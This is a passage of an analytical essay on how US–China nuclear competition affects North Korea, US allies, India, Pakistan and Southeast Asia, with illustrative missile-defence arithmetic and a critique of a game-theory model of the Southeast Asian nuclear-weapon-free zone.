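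These successes don't really contradict Kim's pessimism, because neither power lost influence when a reactor in Ghana changed fuel, whereas North Korea's future affects US bases, alliances and China's border. The two chapters are most similar on the possible collapse of the North Korean regime. Pomper and Gogna want a joint plan for securing its weapons. Kim also wants the two powers to discuss such a crisis, but she expects China to fear North Korea's reaction and suggests that Washington may have to explain its intentions without getting an answer.

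### Force against Iran

In 2021 Santoro advised Washington to pursue negotiations with both North Korea and Iran. The United States and Israel have since gone to war with Iran. According to the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026), the war raised energy prices around the world. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judged that, as of November 2026, US and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into giving up its programme had not succeeded.

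The war also shows how little protection triangulation can provide. Iran signed a 25-year agreement with China in 2021 that covered military and security cooperation as well as trade, but the United States still attacked Iran. North Korea, which has around 50 warheads by the estimate Hynd and Broad use, has not been attacked in a similar way. Kim Jong Un has declared its nuclear status "absolutely irreversible". He probably held this position before the war, since North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in 2023, but the contrast with Iran will make it harder to persuade him to disarm.

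### Missile defence as a trilemma

US missile defences against North Korea create a security trilemma with China. A calculation with invented numbers shows why China objects to defences that could not stop its full arsenal.

Suppose North Korea has 10 missiles that can reach the United States. Washington builds 40 interceptors, enough to fire four at each missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. A missile gets through only if all four miss, which happens with probability 0.5⁴, or 1/16. On average, about 0.6 of the 10 missiles get through.

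If China had 100 warheads that could reach the United States and fired them all, the 40 interceptors would stop about 20 and the other 80 would arrive, so Americans can fairly say that the system could not stop such an attack. But China's declared policy is to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. If a US first strike destroyed 90 of the warheads, the remaining 10 would face the same 40 interceptors as North Korea's 10 missiles, and again only 0.6 would arrive on average.

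North Korea then doubles its force to 20 missiles, and the United States doubles its interceptors to keep the same level of protection. China's 10 surviving warheads now face eight interceptors each. The number expected to get through falls to 0.04, although the United States has made no decision about China. To recover, China triples its arsenal to 300.

| Attack on the United States | Warheads fired | Interceptors | Expected to arrive |
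|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea fires everything | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| China fires everything | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| China retaliates after losing 90% | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| The same, after the US doubles its interceptors | 10 | 80 | 0.04 |
| The same, after China triples its arsenal | 30 | 80 | 5 |

Real interceptors might do much worse, especially against decoys. A first strike that destroys 90% of China's warheads is also a severe assumption, and the mobile missiles and submarines that China has been building make such a result less likely. Still, planners in Beijing have to consider bad cases, and a defence of fixed size matters most to a state that expects to retaliate with only the warheads that survive a first strike.

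Each party has responded in ways that worry the others. China has improved its ability to penetrate defences and built more missiles. Liang (2026) reports a US intelligence finding that China has put ICBMs in a third of the silos at its new bases, which would be roughly 107 of the 320. North Korea has tested shorter-range missiles designed to evade defences and wants missiles that carry several warheads. In January 2025 President Trump announced "Golden Dome for America", a large expansion of US air and missile defence. A project on that scale will make it harder to convince Chinese experts that US defences are meant only for North Korea.

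This trilemma has already hurt South Korea. In 2016, Seoul agreed to host THAAD, a US system for intercepting shorter-range missiles. China feared that the system's radar could also track Chinese missiles, and it retaliated against South Korean trade. Hynd and Broad report that many South Koreans thought Washington did too little to help, and they count the episode among the sources of distrust in the alliance.

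A limit on North Korea's long-range missiles would mean that the United States needed fewer interceptors and China had less to fear from those interceptors. But Hynd and Broad describe a persistent worry in Seoul that under such a bargain North Korea might stop developing ICBMs and keep the nuclear weapons that can hit South Korea.

### Who is under the umbrella

Brad Glosserman's chapter in the 2021 book covers Taiwan and US allies in Asia. In Santoro's summary, all of them have a special relationship with Washington and a difficult, generally distrustful one with Beijing, but US guarantees to them differ. Japan, South Korea and Australia have defence treaties with the United States and come under its nuclear umbrella. Taiwan has neither, though US law requires Washington to support it militarily, without promising that Americans will fight for it.

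The allies' main fear is that the United States may lack the resolve to defend them. To defend an ally with nuclear weapons, a US president would have to accept the risk of retaliation against American cities. South Koreans ask whether Washington would "trade San Francisco for Seoul", a doubt that grew as North Korea developed missiles that may be able to reach the US mainland. China's larger arsenal raises the same doubt for Japan, Australia and South Korea. In his talk for VCDNP, Santoro said that extended deterrence had become riskier for the United States, so allies worried about whether it would act.

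Missile defences and weapons that can destroy Chinese missiles would limit the damage to American cities, which makes the US promise to defend its allies more believable but also alarms China. If the United States instead openly accepted that China could always retaliate, China might relax, but Japan and South Korea could conclude that American nuclear protection was no longer reliable.

In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, Acton and Panda (2026) expect US commitments to become less credible whatever Washington does. They also doubt that the alliances will remain politically durable.

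### How the umbrella looks from Beijing

Chinese participants in Pacific Forum's dialogue complained about extended deterrence for years. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, helps to explain why in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026). He writes that mainstream Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether the state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war.

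The US umbrella fails the first test by design, because Washington keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, including to protect allies' vital interests. It could in principle answer a conventional attack on Japan with a nuclear strike. Chinese analysts think the United States also fails the second test, because it seeks "damage limitation", which means reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do. American officials consider damage limitation a sensible precaution and deny that they plan to fight and win a nuclear war. They think China is more likely to be the aggressor, and they expect it to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war.

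Zhao wants both governments to examine how their policies look to the other side. He sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon. He explains persuasively why neither side feels reassured, but better understanding would not remove the conflict over alliances. An American pledge never to use nuclear weapons first would satisfy the Chinese test but take away part of what the allies value.

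China has also campaigned against NATO's nuclear sharing, under which European allies host US nuclear weapons and train to deliver them. It argues that the practice violates the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and that Washington might copy it in Asia. According to a summary by Pacific Forum (2025), William Alberque rejects the legal claim and calls the fear about Asia unfounded. "Unfounded" seems too strong, since South Koreans who favour nuclear weapons have discussed nuclear sharing as one option, although US officials have shown no wish to offer it.

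### The Washington Declaration

In a 2022 Chicago Council survey, 71% of South Koreans supported an independent nuclear weapons programme and 56% wanted US tactical nuclear weapons back in the country. On 11 January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons or bring in tactical ones if the North Korean threat got worse. On 26 April he and President Biden announced the Washington Declaration.

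South Korea declared "full confidence" in the US umbrella and reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The United States promised more visible deployments, beginning with a visit by a nuclear-armed submarine. The two countries also created a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss nuclear planning. South Korea would plan and train to use its conventional forces to support US nuclear operations (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023).

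Yoon's remark may have been a bargaining move. Hynd and Broad point to a US indictment of an alleged South Korean agent, which alleges that a South Korean official said in a conversation the day before Yoon spoke that Seoul wanted a nuclear consultation group with the United States. The director of South Korea's National Security Office, however, said that the Americans had proposed a separate document. Both accounts could be true if Seoul wanted the group and Washington wanted a written commitment in return.

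The allies soon disagreed about what their agreement meant. A South Korean official said South Koreans would feel they were sharing nuclear weapons with the United States, and a White House official replied that this was not de facto nuclear sharing. Biden stressed that he alone could order the use of US nuclear weapons. The conservative newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* complained that the agreement had tightened South Korea's "nuclear shackles".

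Hynd and Broad find that the United States and South Korea have largely carried out the Washington Declaration, with consultations, deployments and joint exercises. But it has had little effect on how South Koreans see the US guarantee, and Hynd and Broad conclude that it has not done enough to restrain South Korea's nuclear ambitions. They blame unclear commitments, the limited substance of the agreement and doubts about whether it will last. Biden and Yoon, who issued it, have both since left office.

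The 71% figure predates the Declaration, so it measures the demand that the two presidents faced, not what they achieved. Support may also be less firm than the figure suggests, since Hynd and Broad cite research showing that South Koreans become less keen on nuclear weapons when they learn about the likely economic sanctions. The Declaration could have restrained the South Korean government by recommitting it to the NPT, even if it did not change public opinion.

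### Santoro's forecast and the 2026 defence strategy

In 2022 Santoro predicted that deterring China would become a more collective effort, that conventional forces would be central to it, and that Washington would ask more of its allies. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 largely fits this prediction. *The United States' 2026 National Defence Strategy* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) lists the strategy's four main aims as deterring China, defending the US homeland, increasing burden-sharing by allies and strengthening the arms industry.

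South Korea is the clearest Asian case. The strategy, as quoted by Fortune (2026), describes it as capable of taking "primary responsibility" for deterring North Korea, with "critical but more limited" US support. *What 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy means for Korea* (2026), a commentary in The Korea Times, notes that the nuclear umbrella remains in place, so the larger burden is conventional, as Santoro expected. In its news coverage, The Korea Times (2026) expected faster talks on giving Seoul wartime command of its forces and on using US troops in Korea more flexibly. Those troops could then matter more in a conflict with China.

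Santoro's explanation is weaker than his prediction. He attributed the shift to the growing burden of extended deterrence in Asia, but the Pentagon asks European allies to take over their own conventional defence in almost the same words, and it calls Russia a "manageable" threat. The Asia Business Daily reports a similar demand for the Middle East. Because the policy covers all these regions, it probably stems more from the Trump administration's general view of alliances than from China's nuclear arsenal.

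He also did not foresee that the strategy would not mention Taiwan. The 2022 version promised to support the island's self-defence. The new one calls for "respectful relations" with China and more contact between the two armed forces. Japan's relations with China have worsened since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made comments about Taiwan that angered Beijing.

Allies with stronger conventional forces will also have more influence over how a nuclear crisis develops. Australia, Japan and South Korea are acquiring long-range missiles. In a 2025 Pacific Forum paper, Rupert Schulenburg connects the trend among US allies to doubts about extended deterrence. *Allies, Escalation, and the Next Crisis in the Indo-Pacific* (Zala, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses what might happen if an ally and Washington saw such a crisis differently. Some Chinese missiles can carry either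 nuclear or conventional warheads, so a Japanese strike on a launcher that Tokyo believed to be conventional could destroy part of China's nuclear force. Beijing would then have to decide whether the United States had approved the attack.

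## India, Pakistan and Southeast Asia

Unlike the US allies in Asia, India and Pakistan have their own nuclear weapons and are not covered by the US nuclear umbrella. Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the 2021 book's chapter on them. In *Competitive Deterrence?* (2021), Dalton describes conflicting narratives about the nuclear competition among China, India and Pakistan, and asks how US–China rivalry might affect it.

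In Santoro's summary of the chapter, the United States is moving closer to India and deals with Pakistan despite deeply distrusting it. China is close to Pakistan and distrusts India. China and India also have an emerging deterrence relationship, in which each must take the other's nuclear weapons into account. South Asia was never a top priority for Washington, but Santoro notes that it long received more attention than China did because India and Pakistan seemed more likely to use nuclear weapons.

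### From Washington to Islamabad

A US decision could affect Pakistan in four steps:

1. The United States improves its missile defences or its ability to destroy Chinese nuclear weapons.
2. China builds more weapons so that it can still retaliate.
3. India strengthens its own arsenal in response to China's.
4. Pakistan responds to India.

China's doubts about its second-strike capability support the second step, though China's motives are disputed. The later steps depend on how China, India and Pakistan see one another. To study the Chinese side, Dalton and Zhao (2020), in *At a Crossroads?*, reviewed a decade of Chinese writing and, in autumn 2019, interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, researchers and military officers.

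Most of the Chinese experts believed that India wanted nuclear weapons for prestige, so even its nuclear-armed submarine and anti-satellite test caused them little concern. One said that India "is not on the radar screen", and a military expert thought China would stay at least ten years ahead. Dalton and Zhao call the result "decoupled deterrence". India reacts to China, but China does not react to India because it is preparing for the United States. US actions can therefore influence China, and through China influence India, without setting off a Chinese–Indian arms race.

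Chinese deployments suggest somewhat more interest in India than the interviews do. Some missiles in western China may carry nuclear warheads, and their range makes India a likely target. The experts' indifference may also reflect their training, since few Chinese specialists study both South Asia and nuclear weapons.

The interviews predate the deadly border clash of June 2020, but Dalton and Zhao doubted that the clash would change the findings much. The long standoff that followed supports their view, because nuclear weapons played no part in it.

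The Chinese experts worried much more about India's ties with the United States than about its arsenal. They feared that the two countries might link their missile defences, which they would see as making India a de facto US ally. Most also opposed admitting India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, partly because membership would make India more important to US strategy.

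### How Indian strategists see China's build-up

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, a former official of India's National Security Council Secretariat, studied Indian reactions for the US Institute of Peace. Between April and August 2023 she interviewed 13 former military officers, six former civilian officials and two scholars. Her interviewees included a former national security adviser and two former commanders of India's nuclear forces.

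*Assessing India's Perceptions of China's Nuclear Expansion* (Rajagopalan 2025) reports that Indian observers broadly agreed that China was expanding its arsenal because of its competition with the United States. Several cited US missile defences and Washington's withdrawal from arms control treaties. The observers disagreed about what India should do.

| Possible Indian response | Main view | Other views |
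|---|---|---|
| Build many more warheads | Do not try to match China | Some wanted far more than the existing 160 or so; others suggested about 250 |
| Resume nuclear testing | Do not test first | New warhead designs might require tests |
| Drop no first use | Keep it, without much enthusiasm | Waiting for an attack before retaliating is foolish |
| Change the mix of forces | No consensus, though many favoured submarines | Land-based missiles are cheaper and easier to develop |

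If India followed that suggestion and went from 160 to 250 warheads, its arsenal would grow by 56%. That is proportionally less than the Chinese build-up it would be responding to, which more than doubled China's stockpile between 2019 and 2026. Rajagopalan expects slow, steady growth, with longer-range missiles and a larger role for submarines.

She acknowledges that her evidence is limited because retired officials can't speak for the current government and she conducted the interviews before China reached 600 warheads. She thinks India could feel pressure to expand its arsenal if China passes 1,000 warheads.

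The interviewees got most of their information about China's arsenal from Western publications, including the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Pentagon reports. Only a handful could read Chinese. American estimates therefore help determine how threatened India feels. The four steps leave out this direct connection between Washington and New Delhi. One interviewee distrusted US sources, thinking Washington wanted India as a buffer against China. But two former diplomats recalled an Indian government assessment that China had begun exploring a nuclear expansion in the late 2000s, well before the silos appeared.

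The Indian interviewees also trusted China's no-first-use pledge more than many Americans do. They expected China to keep it, though perhaps with a policy of launching on warning. Some Indians had suspected that the pledge did not cover territory China claims, such as the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. Chinese experts told Dalton and Zhao that this was a misperception, but they had never cleared it up with India. By 2023 the suspicion had much less influence among Indian strategists.

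### The last step to Pakistan

The evidence is weakest for Pakistan, because neither study interviewed Pakistanis. Dalton and Zhao argue that Indian measures against China may look to Pakistan like an attempt to gain nuclear superiority. This is more plausible for some weapons than for others. Deterring Pakistan does not require a missile that can reach Beijing, but India could use additional warheads or submarines against either country.

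If Pakistan did respond, China would suffer some of the harm caused by its own build-up. China has long helped Pakistan keep pace with India, and a war would endanger its large investments there. Few of the Chinese experts acknowledged this possibility, at least in public.

Nuclear testing could spread from one country to the next much faster than changes in warhead numbers. Rajagopalan considers it almost certain that India would test if China or Pakistan did. When India tested in 1998, Pakistan followed within weeks. If a US test led China to resume testing, India and Pakistan could therefore test soon afterwards, without any of the four countries changing the size of its arsenal.

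### Pacific Forum's work on India

Since the book, most of Pacific Forum's published work on India has been about technology and defence ties. Its 2025 Issues and Insights series included eight papers on protecting semiconductor technology in India, written by fellows in a programme that the US State Department supported. Another volume had a chapter on US–India technology cooperation as a way to limit Chinese influence. Pacific Forum's summaries of the year's volumes mention no study of nuclear stability among China, India and Pakistan. Its two India fellowships, listed in *Publications*, are for technology policy and US–India relations.

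Tourangbam and York use "deterrence" in this broader sense in *Forging US-India partnership for “re-establishing deterrence” in the Indo-Pacific*, a commentary the institute published in 2025. They discuss arms sales, joint production and forces that can operate together, and they want the United States to help India hunt submarines in the Indian Ocean.

That proposal has nuclear implications that they do not discuss. Better anti-submarine forces could protect India's nuclear-armed submarines from Chinese attack submarines. But some Chinese strategists already fear that in a war India would send attack submarines to the South China Sea, where China's missile submarines mainly operate. US help could add to that fear even if Washington intended it for conventional defence.

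### Southeast Asian views

Pacific Forum has done more recent nuclear work on Southeast Asia, a region without nuclear weapons. In spring 2025 it held a workshop in Bangkok for about 20 scholars and officials from Southeast Asia and the West. Santoro (2025), in *Southeast Asia and US-China Strategic Competition*, summarises the discussion and publishes papers by five authors:

- Renato Cruz De Castro on the Cold War experience of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)
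- Ngo Di Lan on national attitudes to US–China competition
- Ristian Atriandi Supriyanto on four possible futures for the region
- Karla Mae Pabeliña on China's nuclear modernisation
- Alvin Chew on civilian nuclear energy

Ngo compares eight countries.

| Country | Relations with the United States | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Ally; increasing military cooperation | Maritime disputes, but important trade |
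| Vietnam | Closer partnership since 2023 | Shared ideology, but maritime disputes |
| Singapore | Hosts US naval forces without a permanent base | Has upgraded defence cooperation |
| Thailand | Long-standing defence ties | Close economic ties and some defence links |
| Indonesia | Cautious security cooperation | Growing economic and maritime cooperation |
| Malaysia | Tries to avoid friction | Officially neutral but moving closer |
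| Cambodia | Strained | Main economic partner and political ally |
| Laos | Minimal | Heavy economic dependence |

Several of these countries side with one power on some matters and hedge on others, so they don't fit into just one of the 2021 book's categories. Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, speaks of a "mix of balancing, hedging and bandwagoning continually", quoted by APLN (2026), a regional network of policy experts.

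According to Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, respondents in a 2026 regional survey narrowly preferred China to the United States if ASEAN had to choose, but more of them worried about China's growing influence than welcomed it.

Pabeliña, a researcher at the Philippine Foreign Service Institute, finds that Southeast Asia largely rejects the logic of nuclear deterrence and remains committed to disarmament, according to Pacific Forum's summary of her chapter. Comments at the workshop partly support this finding. Participants didn't dispute that China was expanding its arsenal quickly, but they didn't consider this a "gamechanger". One asked whether anyone had really expected a rising China to keep a small arsenal.

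Santoro reports that they still considered deterrence in general essential and wanted more of it, especially through economic engagement, together with reassurance for China. Many also thought China would probably threaten to use nuclear weapons in a severe crisis over Taiwan. One participant argued that strategic stability was impossible without nuclear parity.

Santoro wants Southeast Asian experts to learn more about China's nuclear build-up and, where possible, to agree on its dangers, as a first step towards international pressure on Beijing to be more transparent. But Pabeliña warns against forcing the region into nuclear debates. Her caution seems justified, since governments that value their neutrality may resist research that seems intended to recruit them for a campaign against China.

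### The nuclear-weapon-free zone as a game

In 1995 the Southeast Asian states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons from their region. The five recognised nuclear powers can join a protocol that commits them to respect the zone and not to use nuclear weapons against its members. None had joined when Pabeliña published a separate working paper on the subject in February 2025. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had funded the China dialogue, also sponsored the paper.

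The United States has objected to the treaty since the 1990s. The zone includes exclusive economic zones and continental shelves, and Washington feared this would restrict navigation. The rules on port calls by nuclear-armed ships were also unclear. China worried about its territorial claims, but ASEAN agreed to state that joining would not affect them. In 1999 China announced that it intended to be the first nuclear power to sign. The five nuclear powers came close to signing in 2012, but all except China submitted late reservations and ASEAN postponed the ceremony.

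Pabeliña (2025), in *Game Theory*, models the talks as two separate games, one between ASEAN and China and one between ASEAN and the United States. The players in each game take turns, and because the consultations recur, a player's reputation affects later rounds. She assumes that ASEAN acts as one player and wants every nuclear power to join the treaty without conditions. She also assumes Washington and Beijing do not discuss the treaty with each other.

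Saying that it will sign the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty makes China appear more cooperative than the United States. If China did join, it could press Southeast Asian governments to keep out US bombers, ships and submarines that might carry nuclear weapons. China would give up little by signing because it already promises never to use nuclear weapons against nuclear-weapon-free zones.

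The United States would give up more by signing, though less than it once would have, because it removed non-strategic nuclear weapons from its ships after the Cold War. The planned nuclear sea-launched cruise missile, a response mainly to Russia, could bring the problem back and give China a diplomatic advantage in Southeast Asia.

Pabeliña then puts the American and Chinese choices in one table of payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

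| | China signs | China does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **United States signs** | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **United States does not sign** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

She writes that the present situation, in which neither signs, is a Nash equilibrium, but the numbers don't support this. If the first number in each cell is the US payoff, as is conventional, the United States gets 2 for signing and 0 for refusing, whatever China does. China also always does better by signing, so both should sign.

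If the first number is China's payoff instead, mutual refusal is an equilibrium, because neither country gains by signing alone. But China would get nothing if it signed and the United States refused, which contradicts Pabeliña's argument that China could benefit from American refusal.

Her argument works better if signing leaves Washington worse off overall. Suppose the United States gets −1 for signing and 0 for refusing, and China's payoffs are the same as in the first reading. The United States then refuses, and China does best by signing alone.

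This did not happen because ASEAN's policy was that all five nuclear powers should sign together. That let China win goodwill by offering to sign while taking on no obligation. Pabeliña also writes that Southeast Asian states want any nuclear power without outstanding reservations to join as soon as possible. Letting China sign alone would show ASEAN whether the offer was genuine, but it would also give China the advantage over the United States that she describes.

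### What the triangles leave out

ASEAN is difficult to treat as the third party in a triangle because its members may want different things from the United States and China. De Castro recalls that in 2012 Cambodia blocked any mention of a Chinese–Philippine standoff at sea, and ASEAN's foreign ministers failed for the first time to issue a joint statement. Pabeliña assumes that ASEAN acts as a single player, which is reasonable for the treaty's basic aim, since all members share it, but less so for a decision to let China sign first.

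The region's experience also weakens Santoro's suggestion that third states can do much to shape the US–China nuclear relationship. Workshop participants said that their future depended largely on American and Chinese decisions. India has nuclear weapons but hardly figures in Chinese nuclear planning. In both cases, the two larger powers seem to influence the third party more than it influences them.

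Southeast Asian states have some influence because they control access to their territory. In the Bangkok workshop's war game, China invaded Taiwan and then attacked US forces in the Philippines. Most Southeast Asian participants wanted their countries to stay neutral, but the Filipinos wanted theirs to support the United States. A Singaporean said that Singapore would discourage US intervention but support it if it happened. Such decisions could determine which bases and ports the United States can use, and therefore how soon it might have to choose between defeat and nuclear escalation.

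The Philippines fits poorly into the book's category of US allies. It is a treaty ally whose territory could be attacked in a war over Taiwan, but it has also joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Pabeliña interprets as ruling out nuclear protection by another state. Japan and South Korea want Washington to make its nuclear guarantee more convincing, while the Philippines wants American military support without a nuclear guarantee.
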